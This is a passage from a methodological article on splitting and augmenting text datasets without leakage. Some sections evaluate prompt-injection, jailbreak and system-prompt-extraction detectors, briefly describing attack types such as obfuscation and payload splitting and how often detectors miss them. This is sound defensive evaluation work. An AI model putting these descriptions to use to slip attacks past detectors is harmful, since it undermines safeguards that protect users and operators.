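| Mixed | 201 | 62 | 851 | 1,114 |

Yeshpanov split the corpus 80/10/10 by film, so that all reviews of a film are in the same part, and doesn't mention stratification. The sentiment labels still appear in similar proportions in each part. Positive reviews make up 68.0% to 68.7% of each part, and neutral ones 4.2% to 4.6%.

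The languages are split less evenly. Mixed reviews make up 1.0% of the training set, 1.8% of the validation set and 1.1% of the test set. Their relative deviation in the validation set is 63%, compared with 8% for neutral reviews. One likely reason is that the smaller languages are concentrated in fewer films. Among the 600 films with a known country of production, Kazakh reviews make up on average 19% of a film's reviews if it is from Kazakhstan and 0.9% if it is from elsewhere. A few popular Kazakh films could therefore shift the proportions considerably.

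The published counts for each part are broken down by language and by sentiment, but not by both together. In the whole corpus, 62 of the 1,114 mixed reviews are neutral. At that rate, the 109 mixed reviews in the test set would include about six neutral ones. The same calculation gives about 11 neutral Kazakh reviews.

This affects the comparison between languages. The best model had a macro-F1 of 0.81 on Russian, 0.77 on Kazakh and 0.76 on mixed reviews, and Yeshpanov observes that performance follows the amount of data. But the neutral class counts for a third of macro-F1. Suppose the model found two of six neutral mixed reviews and wrongly called one other review neutral. Finding one more would raise F1 on the neutral class from 0.44 to 0.60 and macro-F1 by about 5 points, as much as the gap between mixed and Russian reviews. The gap may well be real, but this test set is too small to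 establish it.

Yeshpanov used two of the remedies above for a second task, predicting reviewers' ratings. Only 266 Kazakh and 150 mixed reviews stated a rating, and 212 of the Kazakh ones were a perfect ten, so the task covers only Russian. Training on the original eleven ratings was also unstable, so Yeshpanov merged them into five classes. Yeshpanov concludes that stronger claims about several languages would need more balanced data or dedicated evaluation sets.

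### Which counts to publish

A statement such as "we used a stratified 70/15/15 split" doesn't let readers check any of this. Baygin and colleagues recommend reporting absolute counts as well as percentages, along with the number and size of the groups. For an augmented dataset, each cell needs three counts, because rows, source texts and groups can differ widely. Here is a possible entry for one cell, in which each training text has four variants and some texts are translations or near relatives of others:

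| Positive Spanish news | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | 70 | 3 | 3 |
| Source texts | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Groups | 11 | 3 | 2 |

If you count only rows, the test share of this cell looks like 4%, but 15% of its source texts are in the test set. The three test texts come from two groups, so they provide only two independent pieces of evidence.

Along with this table, a developer should publish:

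- the number of groups with members in more than one part, which should be zero
- every empty cell, and every cell below the minimum count
- the largest relative deviation, and the cell and part where it occurs
- the share of each cell's test texts that come from its largest group
- any merged cells, unequal test shares and weights
- the part assigned to each group identifier, with the software version and random seed

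The list of assignments is the most useful item, because anyone who has it can recompute the others. It also lets later users add variants or new translations to the correct side of the split.

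## When should a whole language, domain or attack type be held out?

A stratified group split tests a model on new texts from languages and domains that also appear in its training data. To test how the model handles an unfamiliar language, domain or attack type, the developer has to keep every example of it out of training instead.

### Matching the split to the claim

Baygin and colleagues recommend deciding what will be new when the model is in use, then holding out that unit. If a medical dataset mixes patients from several centers, a split by patient can support a claim about new patients at those centers, but not about a new center. Repeating the split doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate for the same centers more stable.

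| What will be new in use | What to hold out |
|---|---|
| Texts | Lineage groups, with cells balanced |
| Domain | Every text from one domain |
| Language | Every text in one language |
| Attack type | Every example of one type |
| Domain and language together | Every text from the domain or in the language |

A company whose customers write only in English and Spanish can rely on the stratified score. If it is about to open in Egypt and has no Arabic training texts, it needs a score on a language the model was not trained on. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, concludes that the right split depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

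The two kinds of score can be close or far apart. *REVELIO* (2025) describes models that estimate how much load an activity places on the person doing it. Removing an activity from the training data lowered AUC by 0.05 to 0.09 for three of the four activities tested. For the fourth, driving, AUC fell by 0.47 to 0.48, to about the level of guessing or below.

### A prompt-injection detector

A prompt injection is text written to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) created 5,441 synthetic prompts and fine-tuned the language model DeBERTa-v3 to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones.

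In one test, Akhi held back a random 10% of the training prompts, and the classifier labelled all of them correctly. In the other, the training data lacked three types of prompt: obfuscation (such as encoded or reversed text), payload splitting (an instruction cut into two pieces for the model to reassemble) and prompts in other languages. Accuracy was 75.5%.

The difference of almost 25 points may reflect the new attack types as well as inflation, because the second test changed both the attack types and the source texts. Inflation is only the difference between the reported score and the score on new source texts. Some inflation is plausible, since 70.1% of the prompts held back at random shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt.

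Akhi's results by category make it possible to separate the two changes, because the second test set also contains familiar prompt types with new wording. The table regroups those results, which average 75.3% accuracy over three repeat runs.

| Test prompts | Number | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar attack types, new wording | 323 | 100% |
| Familiar harmless types, new wording | 410 | 92% |
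| Payload splitting (withheld) | 180 | 88% |
| Obfuscation (withheld) | 300 | 18% |
| Other languages (withheld) | 16 | 88% |

Accuracy was about 95% on the familiar types and 46% on the withheld ones, so errors on familiar types account for only about 3 of the 25 points, and errors on withheld types for the other 22. These results suggest that the random split inflated the score for familiar types by about 5 points, but this estimate is rough because the two test sets contain different mixes of familiar types.

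A further experiment suggests that the unfamiliar types caused most of the drop. After Akhi added 24 obfuscation and payload-splitting attacks to the training data, the classifier detected every test attack of those two types, even though the test attacks were built from templates not used for the added ones.

The 70.1% overlap is also less serious than it looks. About two thirds of the training prompts open with one of 12 task instructions, such as a request to summarise a document, so many prompts begin alike. These openings are little help in predicting the label, because harmless and malicious prompts share them. Repeated attack lines would be a more serious leak, but comparing the first 50 characters will usually miss them.

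The 75.5% also depends on the share of unfamiliar prompts in Akhi's test set, which is 40%. If it were 10%, the same classifier would score about 90%. A separate score for each held-out type is more informative, particularly when the classifier scores 88% on one type and 18% on another.

A test set for a held-out attack type should also include harmless prompts of the same form. All of Akhi's obfuscated and split prompts were attacks, so the classifier could do well by treating any encoded text as malicious. On a separate set of prompts with new structures, the 24 added examples raised detection of obfuscated attacks from 23% to 96%, but the classifier accepted 9% of harmless obfuscated prompts, down from 92%.

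### One jailbreak corpus, two splits

A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to get a language model to produce content it is supposed to refuse. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) combined nine public sources into a corpus of 43,523 jailbreaks and harmless prompts, and split it in two ways. The first split shuffled all the prompts and divided them 70/15/15. The second used four sources for training and validation and the other five only for testing.

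The table shows F1 and recall for the jailbreak class. The first three models use word counts (LightGBM is a tree-based method similar to XGBoost), and the next two are fine-tuned language models. The last row is a rule that labels every prompt a jailbreak.

| Model | F1, shuffled | F1, by source | Recall, shuffled | Recall, by source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.960 | 0.114 | 94% | 6% |
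| LightGBM | 0.968 | 0.412 | 96% | 26% |
| SVM | 0.964 | 0.424 | 96% | 27% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.963 | 0.645 | 96% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.974 | 0.795 | 97% | 67% |
| Always "jailbreak" | 0.70 | 0.985 | 100% | 100% |

The five models look nearly equal on the shuffled split but differ widely on the split by source. The F1 columns are not comparable because jailbreaks make up 53% of the first test set and 97% of the second. On the second, the rule that ignores its input beats every model in the table. Recall is the better comparison because it doesn't depend on the class mix, but it needs a false-alarm rate alongside it. The second test set has only 100 harmless prompts, all from one source, too few to estimate that rate well.

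The fall in recall again combines several effects. Majhi and colleagues checked the shuffled split only for identical texts, so reworded versions of one jailbreak could be in both the training and test data. The five test sources also contain different kinds of attack from the four training sources. Some test sources, such as AdvBench, consist mostly of direct harmful requests.

A model trained on one of these splits can't be tested fairly on the other. Majhi and colleagues also report an F1 of 0.997 for a version of Gemma trained on the shuffled data and tested on the five "held-out" sources. About 70% of the prompts from those sources would have been in its training set. The same model scored 0.795 when trained only on the other four sources.

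### Crossing two kinds of novelty

When each record combines two parts, such as a document and an attack, a crossed design can test new documents and new attacks separately. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, used one to study attacks that try to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. They had 212 sets of instructions and 83 attack templates, and reserved 30% of each for testing. They paired the instructions with attacks or with harmless questions, and tested four combinations:

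| | Attack seen in training | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructions seen in training** | New pairings of familiar parts | New attacks only |
| **New instructions** | New content only | Both new |

If the score drops on pairs where both the attack and the instructions are new, the other three test sets help show which one caused the drop. When 30% of attacks and 30% of instructions are held out, about 49% of all possible pairs contain nothing new, 21% have only a new attack, 21% have only new instructions, and 9% have both. Training data can come only from the 49%.

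The same design can use the 320 mixed prompts discarded in the earlier example of filled templates, which held out 4 of 20 templates and 10 of 50 phrases. These prompts can form two more test sets, one with 160 prompts that put held-out phrases in training templates and one with 160 that put training phrases in held-out templates.

For a second task, Zhang and colleagues held out whole collections, training on encyclopedia and finance texts and testing on emails, biomedical documents and scientific claims. This tests performance on new domains, while the reserved instructions in the first task test it only on new content of a familiar kind.

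Essay scoring has a similar structure, because each essay can receive a score on several criteria. *When Rubrics Change* (2026) holds out 20% of the essays together with both criteria for one of three skills. It repeats this for the other two skills so that the result doesn't depend on which skill is held out.

To test two new things at once, the developer has to remove both from training entirely. Removing only their combination is a weaker test. For example, if a detector of AI-written text is trained without news written by Llama models, it can still learn from Llama's stories and from news written by other models. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) covers such detectors across ten domains and seven model families. It describes one of its tests both as removing the domain and the model family entirely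 and as removing only their combination.

### Applying this to languages and domains

Consider again the dataset of 480 sources in three languages and four domains, with 40 sources in each combination. Suppose the developer wants to know how the model would do on an unfamiliar language and an unfamiliar domain, and chooses Arabic and customer support to stand in for them. If no source is a translation of another, the split could look like this:

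| | News, reviews, forums | Customer support |
|---|---|---|
| **English, Spanish** | 204 for training and validation, 36 for testing | 80 for testing |
| **Arabic** | 120 for testing | 40 for testing |

The 36 test sources from familiar languages and domains give the ordinary stratified score. The other three test sets measure performance on a new domain, a new language, and both at once.

Translations change these numbers, because removing the Arabic texts from training leaves behind the English originals of any translated test texts. The developer should therefore assign lineage groups first and test only on Arabic texts with no relative in training. If all the Arabic texts were translations of the English ones, the developer could use only 18 of the 120 Arabic texts in the familiar domains. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their method on held-out content that they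 had translated into five languages.

Translated texts can also be a poor substitute for texts that people wrote in the held-out language. In *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) compared questions written for speakers of 30 languages with questions translated from English. For some languages, a model's score differed by up to 22 points between the two sets. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so translations may be good enough for choosing a model but not for predicting how well it will work in a given language.

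A model trained without Arabic may score low on Arabic because the language is unfamiliar or because the Arabic texts are harder. To check, the developer can train a second model on the same number of texts, including some Arabic ones unrelated to the test texts, and score both models on the same Arabic test set. The difference between their scores estimates how much the lack of Arabic training data lowers the score.

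### What holding out costs

In this example, the crossed design halves the data available for training and validation, from 408 sources to 204. After the tests, the developer can still train the released model on all the data. The held-out scores then measure how well a similar model performs on an unfamiliar language or domain, not how well the released model performs on Arabic.

A larger problem is that most datasets have few languages or domains to hold out. El Attar and colleagues compared detectors trained on a domain with detectors trained only on the other nine. Macro-F1 was 10.3 points lower on average without the domain, but the change ranged from a gain of 1.2 points on scientific writing to a loss of 23.3 on short stories. A developer who held out only scientific writing would wrongly conclude that detectors perform as well on new domains as on those they were trained on.

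If we treat the ten domains as a random sample, a rough 95% interval for the average loss is 4 to 17 points. With three domains and the same spread, the margin would be almost useless, at about 22 points either way. With one domain, we can't calculate a margin. Adding more records from the same domains would barely narrow the margin. *KinyaMed* describes an evaluation set with 17,942 rows made from only nine sentences, and its developer concluded that the set could not support a verdict.

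Holding out each unit in turn avoids relying on a single choice of held-out unit, but requires training a separate model for each. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) did this with 17 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when the test dataset was excluded from training. For the six datasets with official test sets, leaving the dataset out of training lowered accuracy on its test set by 1 to 25 points.

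The result also depends on how similar the remaining training data are to the held-out data. When Fomin held out the two datasets of harmful requests one at a time, the classifier detected 71% of the requests. Holding out both together reduced this to 45%. Holding out one dataset is therefore a weak test of a new attack type if another dataset covers the same type. Fomin also warns that the datasets may not resemble the prompts real users send, in which case the score could be too high or too low.

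Developers who split by language, domain or source still have to check for related records across the boundary, because copies of held-out texts can remain in the training data. Fomin found exact duplicates across datasets, amounting to 10.5%, all of them harmless prompts. Fomin writes that holding out whole datasets eliminates this leakage, but the copies in the other datasets would still be used for training.

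### Which scores to report

For a model that will meet both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text, a developer should report these scores side by side:

| Score | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Stratified group split | Performance on new texts of familiar kinds |
| Each held-out language, domain or attack type | Performance on one unfamiliar kind |
| Two kinds of novelty together | Performance when both are unfamiliar |
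| The same held-out texts, with related kinds of text in training | How much of the drop comes from unfamiliarity |

Each score needs to be reported with the number of independent sources behind it and the result of a simple baseline, such as always predicting the most common class. For detectors, recall and the false-alarm rate are more useful than F1 alone. An average over held-out languages or domains should appear next to the individual scores and the number of scores averaged.

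A row-level score is useful only for measuring inflation, so it doesn't belong in this table as a measure of performance. The right comparison is the score on the stratified group split, because both splits cover the same languages, domains and attack types.

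## How are validation and test sets kept free of augmented text?

Developers can keep augmented text out of the validation and test sets by splitting the original texts first and making variants only of the training texts. Any data used to produce the variants, such as the fine-tuning data for a generator or the examples in a prompt, must also come from the training texts.

### The order of operations

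```
for each record:
    assign a source_id (the original it derives from)
    assign a group_id (its lineage group)

set aside existing variants and remove exact duplicates
split the remaining originals by group_id into train, validation, test
save validation and test as read-only files and record their hashes

for each original in train:
    make variants and give them its source_id and group_id

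stop if any group_id occurs in more than one set
stop if the validation or test file no longer matches its hash
```

The developer assigns the identifiers before cleaning the data because cleaning can delete records that connect other records. If two identical texts have different labels, the developer should choose one label or drop both texts before the split, because doing so later would mean editing the test set.

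A downloaded dataset may already contain variants. A variant can go back into the training set if its source is there. If the source is lost, as with a machine translation of a deleted post, the variant can still be used for training as long as no member of its group is held out.

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. Publishing the fingerprints lets others confirm that they have the same test set. A matching fingerprint doesn't show whether anyone has tuned a model on the file.

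The identifier check finds only relationships that the developer recorded. A generated text with no source identifier will pass, even if a language model wrote it by imitating a test post. Each generated text should therefore carry the identifiers of all the texts in its prompt.

Some datasets consist entirely of generated text, so there are no originals to split. The developer can instead split the material from which the text is generated, such as sentence templates. *Using (Not-so) Large Language Models to Generate Simulation Models* (2025) describes a dataset for teaching language models to turn written descriptions of reaction networks into formal models. The developers divided each group of sentence templates 80/20 before generating 800 training pairs and 200 test pairs. No template appears in both sets, but the test set still covers only the kind of text that this generator produces.

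### What the generator may see

Language models often write better training data when the prompt includes real examples, but those examples have to come from the training set. In *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages*, Anikina, Cegin and colleagues (2025) gave the generator ten examples per label and asked for 100 new texts per label. Some prompts also included a description of the label, written by another language model from ten English examples. The examples used to write such a description also have to come from the training set.

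The same rule applies to a retrieval index, a searchable store that a generator or classifier uses to find similar texts. If the index includes the test posts, the generator may retrieve one and reword it. The rule also applies to any filter that keeps the generated texts most similar to real ones, because comparing them with test texts would select training data that resembles the test set.

Developers may compare generated texts with the test set to delete matches from the training data. This removes information about the test set from training instead of adding it.

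### Augmenting inside cross-validation

In cross-validation, the developer has to augment the training folds separately in each round. With 100 unrelated posts, five folds and four variants per post, the developer trains the model on 80 posts and their 320 variants in each round, then scores it on the other 20 posts.

If a paraphrase depends only on its source and on a generator that has never seen the dataset, the developer can make all the paraphrases once, store them separately, and in each round add only those whose sources are in the training folds. SMOTE needs a fresh run in each round because its synthetic points depend on neighbouring records. The same applies to a generator that is fine-tuned on the dataset or prompted with examples from it.

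Some software enforces this order. In tidymodels, a collection of R packages for modelling, the resampling steps default to `skip = TRUE`. According to its documentation, this setting applies SMOTE when the software prepares the training data but skips it for new data. In an example with 180 majority and 20 minority records in training, SMOTE raises the minority to 180, while the held-out set keeps its 45 majority and 5 minority records. The `Pipeline` class of the Python library imbalanced-learn works the same way.

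These tools only control augmentation that runs as a step inside them. If a file already contains paraphrases as ordinary rows, the software can't distinguish them from originals and will put them in the scoring folds. The developer has to split by group and remove the paraphrases from the scoring folds.

### Why validation data should stay original

Developers often use validation data to choose how much augmented text to train on. *PromptAug* (2025), for example, made variants only from training texts and kept the validation and test sets original. Based on validation results, it used one augmented record for every ten originals in a dataset about conflict, but one for every original in a dataset about emotions. If the validation set had been full of similar variants, more augmentation could have scored better simply because the models had learned to handle that kind of text.

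The main evidence against keeping validation data unaugmented comes from images. *Which data subset should be augmented for deep learning?* describes a 2023 experiment in which four neural networks learned to classify 11,759 photographs of bladder tissue as cancer or inflammation. Rotating and flipping produced eight versions of each photograph. The experiment compared 11 combinations of when to augment and which sets to include, using a 60/20/20 split repeated over five folds. The table groups these combinations by how the training data were made. The middle column is calculated from the split and the number of versions.

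| When the training images were augmented | Originals represented in training | Test performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | Lowest |
| After the three-way split | 60% | Higher |
| After removing the test set, before separating validation | About 80% | Slightly higher again |
| Before any split | Nearly 100% | Highest, but inflated |

Augmenting before any split gave accuracies of up to 99.4%, compared with 97.2% for the other orders on augmented test images. The gap is only about two points because the task was easy, but it makes the error rate look like 0.6% instead of 2.8%.

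Augmenting the text before splitting off the validation set leaked information between training and validation, and validation accuracy was much higher than test accuracy. The study still recommends this order, arguing that the leak did no harm because training stops when validation accuracy stops rising, however high it is.

Test performance was probably slightly better because augmenting before the split gave the training set versions of a third more original photographs. A developer can get the same benefit without a leak by using a clean validation set to choose the settings and the length of training, then training again on the training and validation sets combined. Training also took longer than when the two sets were augmented separately, although the sets were the same size. This suggests that the leaky validation accuracy kept rising for more rounds.

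The study used validation accuracy only to decide when to stop training, not to choose between models. Leaks can do more damage when choosing between models, since they changed the ranking of models in the Reddit and depression experiments described earlier. The study doesn't mention keeping photographs from the same slide in the same split. With about 130 photographs per slide, all of its test scores may be higher than the models would get on new patients.

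### When there is little or no validation data

Another objection is that small projects can't spare texts for validation. In *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario*, Piedboeuf and Langlais (2024) point out that augmentation experiments often train on a few tens of texts and validate on a few hundred. Someone with a few hundred labelled texts would normally train on most of them.

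The table compares four ways of using the data, with the language model BERT and five text datasets. Scores are averages in percent (accuracy for two-class tasks, macro-F1 for the others). "Generated texts" are new examples that GPT-3.5 wrote when given three real ones, and "more real texts" are additional human-labelled examples.

| Validation data | No augmentation | Copies | Word edits (EDA) | Generated texts | More real texts |
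|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None available | 47.9 | 49.6 | 49.1 | 57.2 | 68.8 |
| All moved to training | 75.8 | 78.6 | 77.8 | 71.6 | 82.4 |
| 10 texts kept, rest moved | 64.6 | 66.3 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 69.4 |
| 250 texts kept, rest moved | 64.7 | 65.8 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 69.9 |

Most of the 11-point gap in the table must come from how the models were trained, rather than from the loss of training texts to validation. Holding back ten texts barely shrinks a training set of several hundred, and holding back 250 was no worse than holding back ten. Without a validation set, training ran for only four to eight passes over the data. With one, it apparently continued until 50 passes had brought no improvement. Piedboeuf and Langlais suspect that those models overfitted, but still conclude that a developer with a few hundred texts should train on all of them.

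These results therefore don't justify putting variants in a validation set. A developer with few texts can use cross-validation over groups to choose the settings and the number of passes, then train on all the development data. The test set should still stay separate.

The copies in the table are a useful baseline. In their main experiment, which started from 20 texts, Piedboeuf and Langlais tuned the training carefully before adding augmentation. The average score was 56.6 without augmentation, 57.6 with copies, 57.8 with word edits and 70.7 with more real texts. They argue that much of the benefit reported for older augmentation methods came from training an undertrained model for longer. A developer who wants to know whether paraphrases help should compare them with plain copies, on original validation texts.

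A validation set of original texts still leaks if variants of those texts are in the training set. Piedboeuf and Langlais cite a 2022 paper on few-shot classification, *ALP*, which trained on augmented samples and used the original training sentences for validation. A model validated this way has already trained on variants of the validation sentences, so its score doesn't estimate performance on new texts.

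Sometimes there is no human-labelled validation set. In *RoSE*, Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2025) tested whether synthetic data could help choose which of six language models to use for generating training data. For each model, they trained a small classifier on that model's output, scored the classifier on the other five models' outputs, and averaged the results. They then picked the model with the highest average.

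This method found the best generator in 20 of 33 combinations of task and language. On average, classifiers trained on the chosen generator's data scored 0.76 F1 points below those trained on the best generator's data. Always choosing the largest language model widened that gap to 2.52 points.

The method is much less reliable as a substitute for a real score. Its correlation with performance on human test data was about 0.6. It also needed ten real training examples per label in each prompt. Without them, three simpler methods chose better generators. Synthetic validation data can therefore help narrow a list of generators, but a developer still needs some human-labelled texts to know how well the classifier works.

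When a validation set is very small, a single mistake changes accuracy a lot. The reaction-network study used three hand-written samples to decide when to stop training. They were original and more varied than the training data, but one mistake among three samples changes accuracy by 33 percentage points.

### What recent text studies do

Recent studies of text augmentation generally score models on unaugmented data, but they don't test how scoring on augmented data would change the results. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (2026) compares augmentation methods on seven datasets. It draws 5,000 training texts from each and scores models on the official test split, even for a dataset whose rarest classes have only three training examples.

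*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses augmentation during training but turns it all off during validation, when the model predicts the next token from left to right. The validation set still shared 45 exact texts with the training data, about 0.8% of its documents, so turning off augmentation doesn't replace a search for duplicates.

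An original test set can reveal weaknesses in generated training text, as the results of Anikina and colleagues show. In English, classifiers trained on virtual-assistant requests generated with one of the best prompting methods scored 93.0% macro-F1, compared with 95.3% for classifiers trained on the same number of real requests. In Welsh, the scores were 77.2% and 91.5%. Test data from the same generator could have hidden the gap in Welsh, because it would have contained the same kind of unnatural Welsh as the training set.

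The original texts in a held-out set also have to come from the population the model will be used on. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that augments its patient data and sees an improvement in cross-validation. If it then uses the model in a clinic with different patients, the improvement may disappear or reverse. Without data that represent the new patients, the hospital cannot test whether augmentation helped.

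### Keeping the natural class proportions

A developer can balance the classes in the training set if this improves the validation score. The validation and test sets should keep the proportions that the model will meet in use, because precision and F1 depend on them. If a share $\pi$ of posts is abusive, and the model flags a share $r$ of the abusive posts and a share $f$ of the acceptable ones, then

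$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose the model flags 80% of abusive posts and 10% of acceptable ones. The table shows its scores on a natural test set and on one balanced with variants of the abusive posts, assuming the variants are exactly as hard to classify as the originals.

| Share of abusive posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (natural) | 47% | 80% | 0.59 |
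| 50% (balanced) | 89% | 80% | 0.84 |

F1 rises by 25 points even though the model hasn't changed and every variant is in the same split as its source. On real posts, more than half of the model's flags would still be wrong. A threshold chosen on a balanced validation set will usually also flag too many acceptable posts in practice.

The same effect probably explains most of the nine-point fall in F1 in Zeng and Zhang's breast-cancer study, described earlier, where balanced accuracy barely changed.

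Per-class recall, balanced accuracy and AUC don't depend directly on class proportions, but they can still change if the variants are easier or harder to classify than the originals. If the test set has too few abusive posts, the developer can collect more or hold out a larger share of them and reweight the score, as described earlier.

### Can a test set contain variants if they stay with their source?

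A group split prevents leakage even if the test set contains variants, as long as every variant is on the same side as its source. But a score on a test set that includes augmented text is hard to compare with a score on originals.

More and Bradbury ran two experiments that illustrate this on FlakyCat, a dataset of "flaky" tests, which are automated software tests that sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same version of a program. The task is to identify which of five causes makes a test flaky. The dataset includes two variants of each original test, which its creators made by replacing names and constants with random words and adding unused variables.

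In the first experiment, More and Bradbury trained a model on originals and tested it on 74 other originals. They then added the variants to both sets, keeping each variant in the same set as its original, which gave 868 training items and 218 test items. Macro-F1 rose from 48% to 60%. For tests that fail because of waiting times, F1 rose from 29% to 58%.

This 12-point rise could mean that the variants improved the model, that they were easier to classify, or both. Scoring both models on the same 74 originals would have separated the two explanations. In the bladder experiment, networks trained without augmentation did worse on augmented test images than on plain ones, while those trained with it did about equally well on both. An augmented test set can therefore also make the benefit of augmented training look larger than it is on originals.

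In the second experiment, More and Bradbury trained only on 295 originals. They compared performance on 74 new originals with performance on what they describe as variants of the training cases.

| Cause of flakiness | New originals | F1 on new originals | F1 on variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for another process | 26 | 61% | 69% |
| Unordered collections | 7 | 75% | 88% |
| Concurrency | 9 | 40% | 52% |
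| Time | 8 | 57% | 69% |
| Order of the tests | 24 | 86% | 81% |
| **Average** | | **64%** | **72%** |

The average difference of 8 points is consistent with leakage, but the set of variants seems to include some that weren't made from training cases. It has 717 items, and 295 training cases with two variants each could supply only 590. The counts for each cause suggest that the set contains nearly all the variants in the dataset, including about 140 made from the new test cases. If the model did no better on those 140 than on new originals, the gap for variants of training cases would be about 10 points.

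The baseline results also differ between the two experiments, which is a larger problem. Both experiments include a model trained on about 300 originals and tested on 74 originals, with the same number of tests for each cause in both. Macro-F1 was 48% in one and 64% in the other. This difference is larger than either of the effects More and Bradbury measured, and they don't explain it. Some classes are also very small, so one more correct answer among the seven unordered-collection tests raises recall for that class by 14 points. The experiments support keeping originals and variants apart, but they don't give a reliable size for either effect.

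More and Bradbury recommend a separate validation set of original records. They also ask dataset creators to label augmented records clearly so that others can remove them.

### Robustness tests

To test whether a model's answers change with the wording, a developer can add typos to the test texts or paraphrase them, and score the variants as a separate robustness set. Every variant must come from a test text, and someone should check that its label is still correct.

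Rows from the same source aren't independent. Suppose a robustness set has 1,000 rows, made from 200 test posts with five variants each, and the correlation between results for variants of the same post is 0.6. The formula for effective sample size gives

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1000}{1+(5-1)\times 0.6} = \frac{1000}{3.4} \approx 294$$

At an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 4.6 points, compared with 2.5 points for 1,000 independent rows. Making 20 variants of each post would raise the effective size only to 323, and no number of variants could raise it above 333. Adding 100 new posts with five variants each would raise it to 441.

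The bladder study overstates its precision. It recommends augmenting the test set partly because this narrows the confidence intervals, but it calculated those intervals as if each image were an independent trial. At 97% accuracy, the 11,759 photographs give a margin of about 0.31 points, and their 94,072 versions appear to give 0.11. If the network always gets all eight versions of a photograph right or all of them wrong, the extra versions add no information and the margin is still 0.31.

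To estimate the uncertainty of a robustness score, a developer can repeatedly redraw the 200 posts with replacement, keeping all the variants of each drawn post together. It is also useful to compare each variant with its own original. A report might look like this:

| Measure | Made-up result |
|---|---|
| Originals labelled correctly | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Variants labelled correctly | 740 of 1,000 (74%) |
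| Posts with all five variants labelled correctly | 120 of 200 (60%) |

The first row estimates performance on new posts. The other two apply only to the kinds of rewording in the robustness set. Pooling all 1,200 examples would give 75%, a figure that mostly reflects how many variants the developer chose to make.

Test-time augmentation is a different technique, in which the system makes several variants of each incoming text, classifies them all and averages the results into one prediction. Ten test posts still produce ten predictions, so this is a fair way to score a system that will also use test-time augmentation once deployed.

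### How published guidance compares

Most guidance agrees on keeping augmented data out of the test set, but it comes mainly from general machine learning and medical imaging.

*RIDGE* (Maleki, Moy and colleagues, 2024) provides a checklist for models that outline organs or tumours in medical images. Under item M-25, researchers should split the data before augmenting and augment only the training set. M-24 gives the same rule for oversampling, and under M-26 researchers must not use test data for any decision about processing or training. Under a separate item on robustness, M-20, they should report failures as well as successes and state their assumptions about the input.

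| Guidance | Training data | Validation data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lones | Augment | Not specified | Keep original |
| Maleki and colleagues | Augment after the split | Keep original | Keep original |
| tidymodels | Resample within each training fold | Don't resample | Don't resample |
| More and Bradbury | Augment | Keep original | Keep original |
| Bladder study | Augment | Augment before separating from training | Augment after separating |

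Of the two problems that Lones warns about, leakage and overfitting to the character of augmented data, a group split solves only the first.

The bladder study's different advice about test data makes more sense for its images than for text. A slide has no natural orientation, so a rotated photograph is as realistic as the original, and a model that fails on it has a real weakness. But a complaint with a random word missing is less realistic than the one the customer wrote, and even a fluent paraphrase may have a style that few customers use.

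## How can leaked variants be found in a dataset that was split badly?

Some datasets come with variants already mixed in and no record of which text each one came from. A developer has to work out the lineage groups from the texts, or look for signs of leakage in the model's scores or in the code that prepared the data.

Boulila and colleagues did this for their Reddit corpus, which combines five public collections. The corpus has 262,276 records about anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal ideation, of which 113,081 are variants with some words deleted or replaced by synonyms. The file marks the variants but doesn't link them to the posts they derive from. They split the file at random, 80/10/10, and checked the result in two ways.

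### Searching for shared wording

The first check looks for test records with nearly the same wording as a training record:

1. List every run of five consecutive words in each record.
2. Measure the similarity of two records by their Jaccard similarity, the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together.
3. Shorten each list with MinHash. A hash function turns every run into a number, and MinHash keeps the smallest. Two records have the same smallest number with a probability equal to their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with 128 hash functions gives each record a signature of 128 numbers, and the share of numbers that match estimates the similarity.
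4. Find likely matches with locality-sensitive hashing (LSH), which cuts each signature into bands and compares only records that agree on a whole band. Without this step there would be about 5.5 billion pairs to compare.
5. Flag a test record if its similarity to any training record exceeds 0.8.

This flagged 7,622 of the 26,228 test records, or 29.1%.

LSH is a matter of chance. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025) gives the probability that two records with similarity $s$ agree on at least one of $b$ bands of $r$ numbers:

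$$P(\text{candidate}) = 1-(1-s^r)^b$$

*RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes a collection of German academic web pages, uses 14 bands of eight numbers. This setting finds 92% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8, but also 56% of pairs with a similarity of 0.7. When the search compared the collection with other datasets, only 19% to 67% of the inexact matches reached 0.8, depending on the dataset.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) computes the exact similarity of each candidate pair before accepting it as a match. This removes false matches but can't recover missed ones. It uses a similarity threshold of 0.95 for two training records and 0.80 if one of them belongs to an evaluation. The lower threshold makes sense because a missed match does more harm in that case.

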